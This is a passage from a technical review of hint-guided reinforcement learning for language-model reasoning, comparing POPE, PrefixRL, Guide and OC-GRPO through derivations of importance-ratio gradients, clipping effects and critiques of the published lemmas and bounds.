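| 256 hard, 256 easy | POPE | 14.3 / 38.9 | 58.8 / 83.9 | 38.1 / 67.2 |
| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | GRPO | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
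| 256 hard, 1,000 easy | POPE | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |

When the hard training problems are given without the hint, POPE beats GRPO by 10 to 15 points at pass@16 in all three settings. The gains on new problems are less consistent. When training uses only hard problems, POPE adds 3.5 points to pass@1 on AIME and 6.8 on HMMT. When training also includes 1,000 easy problems, it adds 0.1 and 3.4. Each competition has only about 30 problems and the scores have no error bars, so I would put little weight on the smaller differences.

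Training the model to imitate the prefixes worked much worse than having it practice continuing from them. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same prefixes, each followed by a successful continuation that the model had written. The fine-tuned model scored 5.1% on the hard problems and 38.1% on AIME at pass@1. Its AIME score was ten points below the starting model's.

Half of POPE's training data consists of problems without hints, so its results don't show how much of the improvement on those problems transfers from the hinted half. The results are consistent with hinted training helping the model begin to solve problems without hints, and ordinary GRPO then producing most of the remaining improvement.

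### PrefixRL and what its theory covers

POPE also needs a known solution to every problem, which can be expensive to obtain, as the newsletter The Batch notes in *Reinforcement Learning With Hints*. For PrefixRL, Setlur and colleagues instead sample responses to each problem from the starting model until one is correct, which takes $1/p$ attempts on average, and store that response as a trace. In the main experiments, they cut three prefixes from each trace, at random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and train on 3,000 problems with prefixes and 1,000 without.

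Setlur and colleagues tested a Llama-3.1-8B model, which they had first fine-tuned on reasoning traces, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. With the same total computation, including that spent finding the traces, hint-free accuracy on the training problems ended 45 points above the strongest baseline for Llama and 30 points above for Qwen. That baseline fine-tunes on the same traces before reinforcement learning, so the traces again helped more as context than as text to imitate.

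They also prove three results. The first concerns whether adding prefixed problems can change which policy is best. It assumes that every stored trace is correct and that some policy $\mu$ available to training writes each trace with probability 1. Let $m$ be the number of prefixed problems, and let $J$ here be the total reward over the bare problems. The combined objective $J_{\text{pre}}$ adds the reward on the prefixed problems, each of which contributes at most 1, so

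$$J_{\text{pre}}(\pi)\le m+J(\pi)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

The policy $\mu$ solves everything, so for $\mu$ the two sides are equal and $J(\mu)$ is the maximum, $J^*$. If $\hat\pi$ maximises the combined objective, then

$$m+J(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\text{pre}}(\hat\pi)\ \ge\ J_{\text{pre}}(\mu)\ =\ m+J^*,$$

and $\hat\pi$ must also be optimal on the bare problems.

The proof is correct, but it relies heavily on the assumption that a single policy can get a perfect score on both hinted and bare problems. Under that assumption, the two objectives cannot conflict at the optimum, but they can conflict during training, which in practice stops well short of the optimum. The theorem does not cover the shortcut example of the previous section because no policy there always succeeds without the hint. The theorem also requires the objective to include the bare problems, as the tabular example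 shows.

The second result bounds how far the trained policy falls short of the best one after $T$ updates with $N$ rollouts each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$J^*-J(\bar\pi_T)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_0)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{T|\mathcal F|}{\delta}}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\bar\pi_T$ is a mixture of the policies from all the updates, and $\mathcal F$ is a finite set of candidate functions for predicting reward from each state. The proof assumes that $\mathcal F$ contains the true function for every policy. The proof is also for an algorithm that fits a reward predictor and starts rollouts from points all along the stored traces, whereas the experiments use rewards directly and a fixed set of prefixes.

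The KL term measures how unlikely the stored traces are under the starting model. Setlur and colleagues estimate it as the logarithm of the number of attempts needed to find a correct trace, which is about 14 for a million attempts. That estimate applies if $\mu$ samples from all of the model's correct responses, but the theorem assumes that $\mu$ always produces one particular trace. The term is then the negative log-probability of that whole trace. This can be far larger when the trace is thousands of tokens long, so the guarantee may be much looser than the estimate implies.

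The third result shows how large the advantage can be in the worst case. Suppose a solution consists of $H$ binary choices and only one sequence earns a reward. With $H=40$, there are about a trillion sequences, and a policy that starts at the beginning will almost never succeed. If it starts after 39 correct choices, it succeeds half the time and soon learns the last choice. It can then learn the 39th, and so on back to the first.

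This argument works even for a tabular policy, because training includes prefixes of every length down to none. It is a proof about learning a solution backwards, one step at a time. It doesn't explain how training on long prefixes alone could improve performance on the problem without a prefix, a gap that Setlur and colleagues acknowledge in their theory.

### Back-generalization

Setlur and colleagues nonetheless found that back-generalization happens. In the main test, they trained the Llama model only on prefixed problems, with prefix lengths within a fixed range, and then measured accuracy at every length. Accuracy rose first near the trained range, then at shorter lengths, and eventually on the bare problems. When the range included only very long prefixes, progress was slower, but accuracy without any prefix had measurably improved after 800 steps. Because the training data contained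 no bare problems, this is cleaner evidence than POPE's that updating the policy with the hint present can by itself improve performance without the hint.

Part of the gain could come from what Setlur and colleagues call stitching, where the model gets better at finishing from intermediate states and sometimes reaches those states unaided. Stitching alone would leave the opening of a hint-free response unchanged. To check this, they trained on prefixes of a single trace for each of two hard problems and tracked the model's strategy with keywords. For one problem, about 90% of hinted responses initially mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, which also appeared in more than half of the prefixes. Training steadily reduced these mentions and increased mentions of a Dirichlet theorem, which had started below 2%. The early parts of hint-free responses changed in the same direction.

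Training therefore changed how the model started the problem without the hint, which stitching cannot explain. Copying cannot explain the change either, because training also moved the model away from the hint's strategy. Keywords on two problems are a crude measure, but the result is hard to explain without shared representations.

In another experiment, the hint was a different problem with its full solution. The training problem asked for the smallest number of games per team in a 30-team league under certain constraints. The hint problem asked about making new friendships among 300 people so that everyone has the same number of friends. Both are about graphs in which every node needs the same number of connections. Training on the league problem with the friendship problem and its solution in context raised pass@4 to 63% on the league problem and 60% on the friendship problem, each tested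 alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the league problem reached only 18% on that problem and transferred little to the friendship problem. With an unrelated geometry problem in context, the results were about the same as with no context.

The model had the friendship solution in view throughout training, so the 60% figure could partly reflect memorisation. Setlur and colleagues checked for this and found that the solution's likelihood barely increased. The trained model preferred a different route to the same answer. They speculate that, while solving one problem, the model backtracks into internal states close to those it would occupy when solving the other, and that reward earned there carries over. *POPE* gives a similar account.

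Prefixes from another model family gave mixed results. With the full method, which also trains on problems without prefixes, Llama learned about as well from Qwen's traces as from its own. When Setlur and colleagues trained Llama only on prefixed problems, Qwen's prefixes still produced back-generalization, but when most of them were long, improvement without hints was limited even after 800 steps. Llama's traces helped Qwen noticeably less than Qwen's had helped Llama, possibly because Llama's states are unfamiliar to Qwen, or because Llama is the weaker model and its traces contain fewer useful ideas.

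### What should stop the transfer

If the overlap account is right, a hint should fail when it takes the model past a step that the model cannot reach by itself. Training would improve everything after that step, but a hint-free rollout would never get far enough to benefit. The closest tests in these papers vary the prefix length. Setlur and colleagues found slower transfer from very long prefixes, as the account predicts. In *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, the shortest workable prefixes gave the best results overall. Revealing the first quarter of every solution reduced the number of unsolved problems no faster than training without hints.

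A hint's length is a poor proxy for reachability, though. PrefixRL did well with prefixes that covered 40% to 80% of a trace, while a quarter of a human solution was too much for POPE. A human solution is concise, so its first quarter may already contain the key idea. The model's own trace includes false starts and checking, and the model wrote all of it. A proper test would compare hints of similar length and similar hinted success rates that differ in whether the model occasionally or never finds the skipped step without help. Neither group ran such a test. Qu and colleagues expect trouble on problems for which the model lacks the necessary knowledge, and suggest that these may require training on the solutions themselves.

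Transfer should also weaken when hinted and hint-free responses have little in common. *POPE* tested this with the modified instruction and PrefixRL with the unrelated problem, and both results agree with the prediction. But both varied overlap indirectly, and neither measured how similar the model's internal states are with and without the hint. Hint reliance, the drop in a response's log-probability when the hint is removed, would have been a simpler check, but neither reported it. Without such a measurement, the account is difficult to refute, because one can explain any successful transfer by saying that the states must have been similar enough.

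The account also implies that small models should benefit less. A model that follows instructions poorly will make little use of a hint it could not have written, and one that rarely backtracks will stay in states it can reach only with the hint. *POPE* uses one 4-billion-parameter model for all its runs. PrefixRL's two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, come from different families and were trained differently, so comparing them reveals little about the effect of size. Later re-implementations of both methods at three model sizes provide a more direct test.

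## Removing the hint and reweighting the samples

Updating the policy with the hint in context improves the hint-free policy only through parameters that the two contexts share. Removing the hint and reweighting the samples targets the hint-free objective $J$ directly, using an importance ratio to correct for the samples having been generated with the hint.

This correction is exact when the ratio covers the whole response. Guide and OC-GRPO apply the correction one token at a time, which changes the objective again. The theory below comes from these two methods.

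### From hinted samples to a hint-free average

For one problem, let $P(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ be the probability of a response without the hint, and let $Q(y)=\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y\mid x,h)$ be its probability under the hinted policy that produced the rollouts. For any function $f$,

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,f(y)\right]=\sum_y Q(y)\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,f(y)=\sum_y P(y)\,f(y)=\mathbb E_{y\sim P}\big[f(y)\big].$$

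If $f(y)$ is $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the right-hand side is the policy gradient of $J$ on this problem. Rollouts sampled with the hint and then reweighted therefore give an unbiased estimate of the gradient without the hint.

The cancellation needs $Q(y)>0$ wherever $P(y)f(y)$ is nonzero. With raw rewards, $f$ is zero on wrong responses, so the hinted policy only has to give nonzero probability to every correct response that the hint-free policy could produce. With advantages, $f$ can also be nonzero on wrong responses, so $Q$ has to be positive wherever $P$ is.

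A language model gives every token some probability, so the condition holds in theory, but sampling settings can break it. Agrawal and colleagues drew their training rollouts with top-p sampling at 0.95, which at each step discards the least likely tokens, those outside the top 95% of the probability. A correct response that needs a discarded token will never appear in the sample, and reweighting the other responses cannot make up for its absence.

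A response can also be possible but too rare to matter in a finite sample. Suppose a problem has three possible responses:

| Response | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, following the hint | 0.001 | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Correct, by another method | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Wrong | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.98 |

The hint raises success from 1% to 50%. The weighted average of the reward over hinted rollouts is $0.49\times0.002+0.01\times0.9$, or about 0.01, which matches the hint-free success rate. But 90% of that average comes from a response that appears in only 1% of hinted rollouts. Most groups of eight rollouts would not include that response, so their estimates would be about ten times too low.

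### Guide and OC-GRPO

Both methods use the same ratio for each token of a hinted rollout:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})}.$$

Guide, which Nath and colleagues published in June 2025, is the earlier of the two. The policy first writes $k$ responses to the bare problem. If any is correct, training proceeds as in GRPO. If all of them fail, the policy writes $k$ more with the hint, and the code pools the two sets and computes advantages over the whole pool. With $S(x)$ for the pool and $c_i$ for the prompt that produced rollout $i$, either $x$ alone or $x$ with $h$, the objective is

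$$\mathcal J_{\text{Guide}}(\theta)=\mathbb E\left[\frac1k\sum_{i\in S(x)}\frac1{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}_{i,t}\Big\}\right].$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the ratio above for token $t$ of rollout $i$, with $c_i$ as the context in the denominator. The hint appears only in the denominator, and only for rollouts that had it. If all eight plain rollouts fail and four of the eight hinted ones succeed, a quarter of the pool is correct, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, whether or not it had the hint. Nath and colleagues dropped the clip because clipping made training diverge, and they reshaped the ratios to strengthen the signal from unlikely tokens.

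OC-GRPO uses the ordinary GRPO objective with $\rho_t$ as its ratio. Every group comes from a single prompt, so the method scores a hinted rollout only against other rollouts with the same hint. Agrawal and colleagues keep the clip at $\epsilon=0.2$ and set $\beta=0$. In the version they recommend, OC-GRPO-Fixed, they choose each hint once, before training. They try increasingly long prefixes of the reference solution, stop at the first that yields a correct response in eight attempts, and add the hinted prompt to the training set alongside the bare problem. OC-GRPO-Adaptive repeats this search during training with the current policy, starting from the bare problem each time.

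The ratio splits into two factors:

$$\rho_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\times\frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid x,h,y_{<t})}.$$

The first factor is GRPO's usual correction for stale samples, and the second corrects for the hint. Agrawal and colleagues take one gradient step per batch, so their first factor is 1 and the ratio measures only the change of context.

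### How the weights divide the credit

To analyse OC-GRPO, Agrawal and colleagues treat each response as a unit, with one ratio $P(y)/Q(y)$, and take the step immediately after sampling, when $\theta=\theta_{\text{old}}$. Let $p$ be the success rate without the hint and $q$ the success rate with it. A correct response makes up a share $Q(y)/q$ of the hinted successes, so the average ratio over those successes is

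$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{Q(y)}{q}\,\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=\frac1q\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}P(y)=\frac pq.$$

By the same steps, the average weight of wrong responses is $(1-p)/(1-q)$. With $p=0.01$ and $q=0.5$, the average weight is 0.02 for correct responses and 1.98 for wrong ones. If the advantage is the reward minus $q$, the weighted advantages average +0.01 for correct responses and −0.99 for wrong ones.

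Agrawal and colleagues interpret this as a way of assigning credit. A success keeps its credit to the extent that the model could have produced it without the hint, and a failure despite the hint gets a larger penalty. Their example is a proof that $|a\cdot b|\le\|a\|\,\|b\|$ for two vectors. They expect a ratio near 1 if the hint is only to consider $\|a-b\|^2\ge0$ and the model does the rest, but the ratio is far below 1 if the model copies the whole argument from the hint.

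The averages limit how often the first case can occur. They depend only on $p$ and $q$, so when a hint raises the success rate from 1% to 50%, the ratio averages 0.02 over the successes, whether the hint was a nudge or a complete solution. Because ratios are never negative, at most 4% of those successes can have a ratio of 0.5 or more. A lightly hinted success can keep nearly all its credit if it is among those few. It can also do so if the hint barely changes the success rate, but then the hint does little to prevent all-fail groups.

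The larger weight on failures can also be explained by how often they occur. Failures make up 99% of hint-free responses but only 50% of hinted ones, so each hinted failure has to count about twice. This explanation is simpler than a penalty for wasting help.

### The exact gradient does not depend on the hint

When $p$ is close to zero, the weight on successes is close to zero as well. Agrawal and colleagues point to the failures as the remaining source of learning, since their weight stays above 1 and their advantage is negative. To test this, let $g$ be the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over correct hint-free responses and $b$ its average over wrong ones. The expected update is the sum of a success term and a failure term:

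$$q\cdot\frac pq\,(1-q)\,g\;-\;(1-q)\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-q}\,q\,b\;=\;p(1-q)\,g-q(1-p)\,b.$$

The quantity $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, called the score function, averages to zero over the policy's own responses, so $p\,g+(1-p)\,b=0$. Substituting $-(1-p)\,b=p\,g$ into the second term gives

$$p(1-q)\,g+pq\,g=p\,g.$$

The expected update is $p$ times the average score of the model's correct hint-free responses, exactly as in training without hints. The hinted success rate $q$ affects only how much of the update comes from successes and how much from failures. At $q=0.5$, each contributes half, and at $q=0.9$, failures contribute nine tenths.

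Failures also contribute an update, but it equals $pq\,g$, which goes to zero as $p$ does. Almost all of the model's responses without the hint are wrong, so lowering the probability of wrong responses in proportion to how often they occur mostly cancels out. At $p=0.01$, the average score over failures is about −0.01 times the average score over successes.

Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that, with the ratio for the whole response, the weighted score still averages to zero under the sampling distribution, so subtracting a baseline that is independent of the response leaves the expected gradient unchanged. GRPO's group mean includes the response's own reward, but this only multiplies the expected gradient by $(G-1)/G$. Agrawal and colleagues' unbiasedness theorem leads to the same conclusion, because an unbiased estimate of $\nabla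 J$ must have the same average under every hint that meets the support condition.

The tabular policy from the discussion of hint-present updates has log-odds of success of $s_x=-4.60$ without the hint and $s_{xh}=0$ with it. The derivative of the hint-free log-probability with respect to $s_x$ is 0.99 for the right response and −0.01 for the wrong one. If four of eight hinted rollouts are right, with advantages of ±1, the product of weight, advantage and derivative is $0.02\times1\times0.99$ for each right response and $1.98\times(-1)\times(-0.01)$ for each wrong one. Both are about 0.02, so the average gradient is too. With a learning rate of 1, hint-free success rises from 1% to 1.02%.

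The reweighted update is better than the hint-present update, which left hint-free success at exactly 1%. But it is no better than GRPO without hints, because hints make nonzero gradients more frequent but smaller. On the same policy, 92% of unhinted groups of eight contain no success and produce no gradient, while a group with one success produces a gradient of 0.33. The average over all unhinted groups is about 0.026, compared with about 0.018 for reweighted hinted groups.

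Steadier steps are still worth having, because a training run sees only a limited number of groups. The improvement depends on which correct responses the hint makes likely. One measure of the noise is the mean square of the weighted reward:

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim Q}\left[\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\,r(x,y)\right)^2\right]=\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)}.$$

Without a hint, $Q=P$ and this equals $p$, or 0.01. If the hint raises the probability of every correct response by the same factor, it falls 50-fold to $p^2/q$, or 0.0002. In the example with three responses, it falls only to about 0.008, because the response that contributes most is almost as rare with the hint as without it. A hint reduces the noise most when the model finds the same correct solutions with the hint as without it, in the same proportions.

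Large gains on nearly impossible problems therefore need a further explanation. Normalisation could explain a little, but dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards only doubles the step at $q=0.5$. The optimiser may matter more. Agrawal and colleagues use AdamW, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If every problem in training is about equally hard, this can enlarge tiny gradients to ordinary steps, and noise becomes the main obstacle. If some problems are easier, their larger gradients dominate the estimate, and the hardest problems still contribute almost nothing.

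Gains could also come from token-level ratios and clipping, because both change the expected update. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, separated the effects of the two using samples from older versions of a policy, without hints. On grade-school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned almost equally well when they removed the ratio weights and kept the clip. Training collapsed when they removed both. Samples from older policies differ less from the current policy than hinted samples can, so the weights may matter more with hints. Even so, an improvement under a clipped, token-weighted objective is not by itself evidence that the importance correction caused it.

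### Guide's lemma and its predicted gain

Nath and colleagues make a stronger claim for reweighting than the identity supports. Their Lemma 1 concerns a single hinted response rather than an average:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)=w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),\qquad w=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y\mid x,h)}.$$

If this were true, then for every response, keeping the hint would produce the same update as removing it and reweighting the sample.

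Nath and colleagues state the lemma without a proof, and it fails in general. Since $\nabla\log\pi=\nabla\pi/\pi$, the two sides immediately after sampling are

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,h)}.$$

The two sides are equal only if the response's probability has the same gradient with and without the hint. When the two contexts have separate parameters, as in the tabular policy, the gradients are perpendicular. For the correct response, the left side's only nonzero component is 0.5, for $s_{xh}$, and the right side's is about 0.02, for $s_x$. Adding the shared skill $c$ from the earlier example raises the gradients' cosine similarity to 0.5, but the lemma requires 1.

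The lemma's corollary states that $w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ have a cosine similarity of 1. This is true because the two vectors differ only in length, but it implies nothing about the hinted gradient. Guide's objective doesn't need the lemma, because importance sampling requires a match only on average, not for each response.

Guide's main theorem predicts how much one step improves the hint-free success rate on unsolved problems. For a problem with hint-free success rate $p$, the predicted gain from plain GRPO is $\eta\,A\,p^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is an advantage term. Guide adds

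$$\eta\,(1-p)^k\,\mathbb E[\hat A_h]\,p,$$

where $\mathbb E[\hat A_h]$ is the average advantage of the hinted rollouts relative to the whole pool. The theorem assumes that this average is positive, which is reasonable. When eight plain rollouts fail and half of the eight hinted ones succeed, it is about 0.58.

The factor $(1-p)^k$ is the chance that all the plain rollouts fail, so it is large on hard problems. But $p$ is small on those problems, and with $k=8$ the product $p(1-p)^k$ falls from about 0.009 at $p=0.01$ to 0.0001 at $p=0.0001$. Nath and colleagues acknowledge this by listing a nonzero hint-free success rate among the conditions for a large gain.

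This prediction is too optimistic for exact reweighting, because the update in their proof leaves out the weight $w$. With the weight included, the expected gradient is proportional to $p\,g$, and a small step along it changes $p$ by an amount proportional to $\eta\,p^2\,\|g\|^2$, the same order as plain GRPO. The change in $\log p$ is then proportional to $\eta\,p\,\|g\|^2$, whereas a hint-present step changes $\log p$ by about $\eta\,g\cdot\nabla J_h$, with no factor of $p$. Exact reweighting therefore changes $p$ very slowly on the hardest problems, although its update is guaranteed to point in the right direction on average. The hint-present update can change $p$ much faster but isn't guaranteed to increase it.

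### One ratio per token

Suppose a hint makes every token of a 500-token solution 0.02 nats likelier, where a nat is a unit of log-probability and 0.02 nats is a change of about 2%. Each token ratio is then

$$e^{-0.02}\approx0.98,$$

while the ratio for the whole response is

$$e^{-0.02\times500}=e^{-10}\approx0.00005.$$

The exact estimator would give this solution almost no weight. But before any clipping or reshaping, the token-level objectives of Guide and OC-GRPO give it 98% of the weight it would have had with no correction. The weights of 0.02 and 1.98 in the credit analysis are averages of whole-response ratios, so they don't describe how OC-GRPO weights tokens in practice.

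A good reason to avoid the whole-response ratio is that it can grow or shrink exponentially with response length, as Yao and colleagues note. Han and Hu add that a few responses with large ratios can then dominate the average. The token-level version is much more stable, but it is an unbiased estimator of a different quantity.

*FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes that quantity as a local surrogate, in which the policy being trained chooses the actions while the histories and continuation values come from the sampling policy. For a hinted rollout, this means the hinted policy writes the response up to some point, the hint-free policy chooses the next token, and the hinted policy finishes the solution. The objective sums the effect of that one choice over every position. It does not measure whether the model could write the opening or finish the solution without the hint.

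In ordinary GRPO, this matters little. The trained and sampling policies start out identical, so the surrogate has the correct gradient at the first step, and the error grows only as the policy moves. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, justify token-level training on these grounds. If each token ratio is $1+\delta_t$ and the $\delta_t$ are small, then

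$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx1+\sum_t\delta_t,$$

and the token-level gradient is a first-order approximation to the exact one. They stress that the two policies have to be close.

With a hint, the gap exists before the first training step, so a smaller learning rate doesn't reduce it. In the 500-token example, each $\delta_t$ is about −0.02 and they sum to about −9.9. The first-order approximation to the ratio is therefore −8.9, but a ratio of probabilities can't be negative, and the true value is 0.00005.

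*FlashREINFORCE* also bounds the error of the surrogate by $A_{\max}T^2\bar\kappa$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage, $T$ is the length in tokens and $\bar\kappa$ measures the average divergence between the two policies at each position. With $A_{\max}=1$, $T=500$ and $\bar\kappa=0.02$, the bound is 5,000, although the success rate must lie between 0 and 1. Keeping the bound below 0.01 would require $\bar\kappa$ to be below about 0.00000004 per token. The actual error may still be small, but the bound doesn't guarantee it here.

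Agrawal and colleagues motivate their correction with an example that shows how the error can arise. With probability $\theta$, the policy chooses a shortcut that works only with the hint. Otherwise, it chooses a robust method with success rate $\beta$. Suppose the first token of the response indicates the choice, and the policy then copies a key result from the hint if it chose the shortcut.

The choice is equally likely in both contexts, so the first token has a ratio of exactly 1 and gets full credit for a success that depended on copying. Before GRPO's normalisation, the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is

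$$\theta\cdot1\cdot\frac1\theta-(1-\theta)\cdot\beta\cdot\frac1{1-\theta}=1-\beta,$$

which is the slope of the hinted objective $J_h$. The token-level correction reinforces the shortcut just as the hint-present update does. Only the copied tokens get ratios near zero. In the whole-response ratio, those small factors multiply the first token's weight as well, so the shortcut earns nothing and the gradient is $-\beta$, the slope of $J$. If the model instead started copying at its first token, that token would have a low ratio too, and OC-GRPO would discount it correctly.

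Something similar can happen without a bad shortcut. In the quadratic problem, suppose a hinted response restates the factorisation $(x-2)(x-3)$ and continues "so the roots are 2 and 3". If the model rarely finds the factorisation without the hint, the ratios are low on those tokens. They are close to 1 on the continuation, because the factors are already in the response and the hint adds little. The token-level update therefore mostly trains the step after the factorisation, much like the masked update on a forced prefix, even though the hint is no longer in the prompt.

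A compromise is to weight each token by the product of the ratios up to and including its own. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes this cumulative ratio and shows that it gives an unbiased gradient for a given token-level advantage. In the 500-token example, the weight would fall from 0.98 on the first token to about 0.007 halfway through and 0.00005 at the end. Because the weight accounts for how unlikely the preceding tokens are without the hint, the continuation after the factorisation would no longer get nearly full weight.

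Multiplying by the earlier tokens' ratios would not fix the shortcut, because its first token has no earlier ratios. That token's advantage should depend on how often the model succeeds after it without the hint, but GRPO calculates the advantage from the hinted rollout's outcome. Correcting for this would require either the later tokens' ratios, which brings back the whole-response product, or some hint-free continuations to measure success directly.

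Agrawal and colleagues describe their estimator as unbiased, with a variance that depends on the length of the hint rather than the length of the response. However, they prove unbiasedness using the ratio for the whole response and bound the variance using the ratio for a single token. The variance bound assumes that each hint token shifts the next token's log-probability by at most a constant $\delta$. For a hint of $n$ tokens, a single token's log-ratio is then at most $n\delta$ in magnitude, regardless of the response's length. Under the same assumption, the log-ratio for a response of $T$ tokens can be as large as $Tn\delta$, so the bound for the unbiased estimator grows with the length of the response.

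## Clipping, variance and unstable ratios

Guide and OC-GRPO use token ratios because the exact ratio for a whole response is usually too noisy. Write $w(y)=P(y)/Q(y)$ for that ratio, with $P$ the hint-free distribution and $Q$ the hinted one, as before. Over hinted rollouts $w$ averages exactly 1, and its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}_Q[w]=\sum_y\frac{P(y)^2}{Q(y)}-1.$$

Suppose a token has probability 0.9 with the hint and 0.3 without it, and the only alternative has probability 0.1 with the hint and 0.7 without it. The ratio is 1/3 if the rollout follows the hint here and 7 if it departs from it. The average ratio is $0.9\times\tfrac13+0.1\times7=1$ and the variance is 4, of which 3.6 comes from the rarer token.

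If a response contains ten independent choices like this one, the second moments multiply and the variance is $5^{10}-1$, or about 9.8 million. A response that follows the hint at all ten points has a ratio of about 0.00002. Responses that depart from the hint at seven or more points carry about 65% of the total weight but occur only about once in 110,000 hinted rollouts. The estimate would therefore be far too small in nearly every group and enormous in a very rare one.

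Tokens that the hint doesn't affect have a ratio of 1 and add no variance. A longer response can have more variance because it has room for more choices that the hint can change. If the hint affects only one early decision and the rest follows from what the model has already written, a long response can be about as stable as a short one.

The success rates alone set a minimum for the variance. Merging all correct responses into one outcome and all wrong ones into another can only lower the sum above, so with success rates $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it,

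$$\operatorname{Var}_Q[w]\ \ge\ \frac{(q-p)^2}{q(1-q)}.$$

For $p=0.01$ this is about 1 at $q=0.5$, 9 at $q=0.9$ and 97 at $q=0.99$. The large ratios occur on failures, whose average weight at $q=0.99$ is 0.99/0.01, or 99. With raw rewards, a failure contributes nothing to the update, so its weight has no effect. GRPO subtracts a baseline, which normally reduces noise but also gives failures negative advantages, so their large ratios enter the update.

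### Hint length and hint information

The variance bound from Agrawal and colleagues covers a single token's ratio and assumes, as before, that each of the hint's $n$ tokens shifts the log-probability by at most $\delta$. The part of the ratio due to the hint is then at most $e^{n\delta}$, and its second moment is at most the square of that, which gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\ \le\ e^{2n\delta}-1.$$

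The bound is correct, but it is only an upper limit, so it doesn't establish the claim that the variance scales with the length of the hint. It grows exponentially with that length. With $\delta=0.05$, it is 6.4 for a 20-token hint and about 22,000 for a 100-token hint. It is also loose. The second moment of the ratio equals the ratio's average under $P$, so it can't exceed the largest ratio, and $e^{n\delta}-1$ is a tighter bound on the variance. In the example with ratios of 1/3 and 7, the actual variance is 4, the tighter bound gives at least 6, and the published one gives at least 48.

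The assumption about $\delta$ is also stronger than it looks, because it has to hold for every hint token, including one that gives away a key number. If that token raises the probability of the right continuation from 0.001 to 0.9, $\delta$ is at least 6.8 and the bound is useless even for a two-token hint. A long hint made up of encouragement and restated definitions, however, might change almost nothing. Hint length is therefore only a rough guide to what matters, which is how much the hint changes the model's choices.

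Agrawal and colleagues conclude that trainers should use the shortest prefix that produces a success. This rule is sensible when the candidates are nested prefixes of one solution, because each longer prefix contains everything in the shorter ones. It is less useful for choosing between different kinds of hint, such as a short one that states the answer and a long one that describes a method. Agrawal and colleagues report no measurements of the variance at different hint lengths.

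### Four cases of the clip

*Beacon* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images using code, also removes the hint from the trained policy's prompt but keeps it in the old policy's context. The stated purpose is to stabilise training. Computing the ratio's denominator with the hint correctly matches how the model produced the sample, but clipping can then take effect from the first step because the two policies see different prompts.

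With $\epsilon=0.2$ and the ratios from the example, the clipped objective for one token has four cases:

| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the objective | Weight on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | +1/3 |
| +1 | 7 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −1 | 1/3 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 7 | −7 | −7 |

A success that follows the hint gets a small gradient, which shrinks toward zero with the ratio but is never clipped. Successes that depart from the hint and failures that follow it get no gradient. A failure that departs from the hint gets a gradient proportional to the ratio, with no upper limit. For example, if a failed response contains a token that has probability 0.001 with the hint and 0.9 without it, the token's weight is −900.

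In ordinary GRPO, that last case is rare. It occurs when a token has become more likely despite its negative advantage, and a large update is useful because it reverses the increase. With a hint in the denominator, a large ratio may only mean that the token is more likely without the hint than with it. Some PPO code adds a second cap for this case, but neither Guide's paper nor OC-GRPO's reports using one.

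The clip also biases the update toward the hinted policy. Suppose the choice between the two tokens has no effect on success, and half of the rollouts succeed whichever one the model picks. The update should leave the choice alone. Without the clip it does so on average, because successes and failures with the same token cancel. With the clip, only the first and last rows of the table survive. Let $s$ be the hint-free log-odds of the hint's token. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $s$ is 0.7 for that token and −0.3 for the alternative, so the expected gradient is

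$$0.9\times\tfrac12\times\tfrac13\times0.7\;+\;0.1\times\tfrac12\times(-7)\times(-0.3)=0.21.$$

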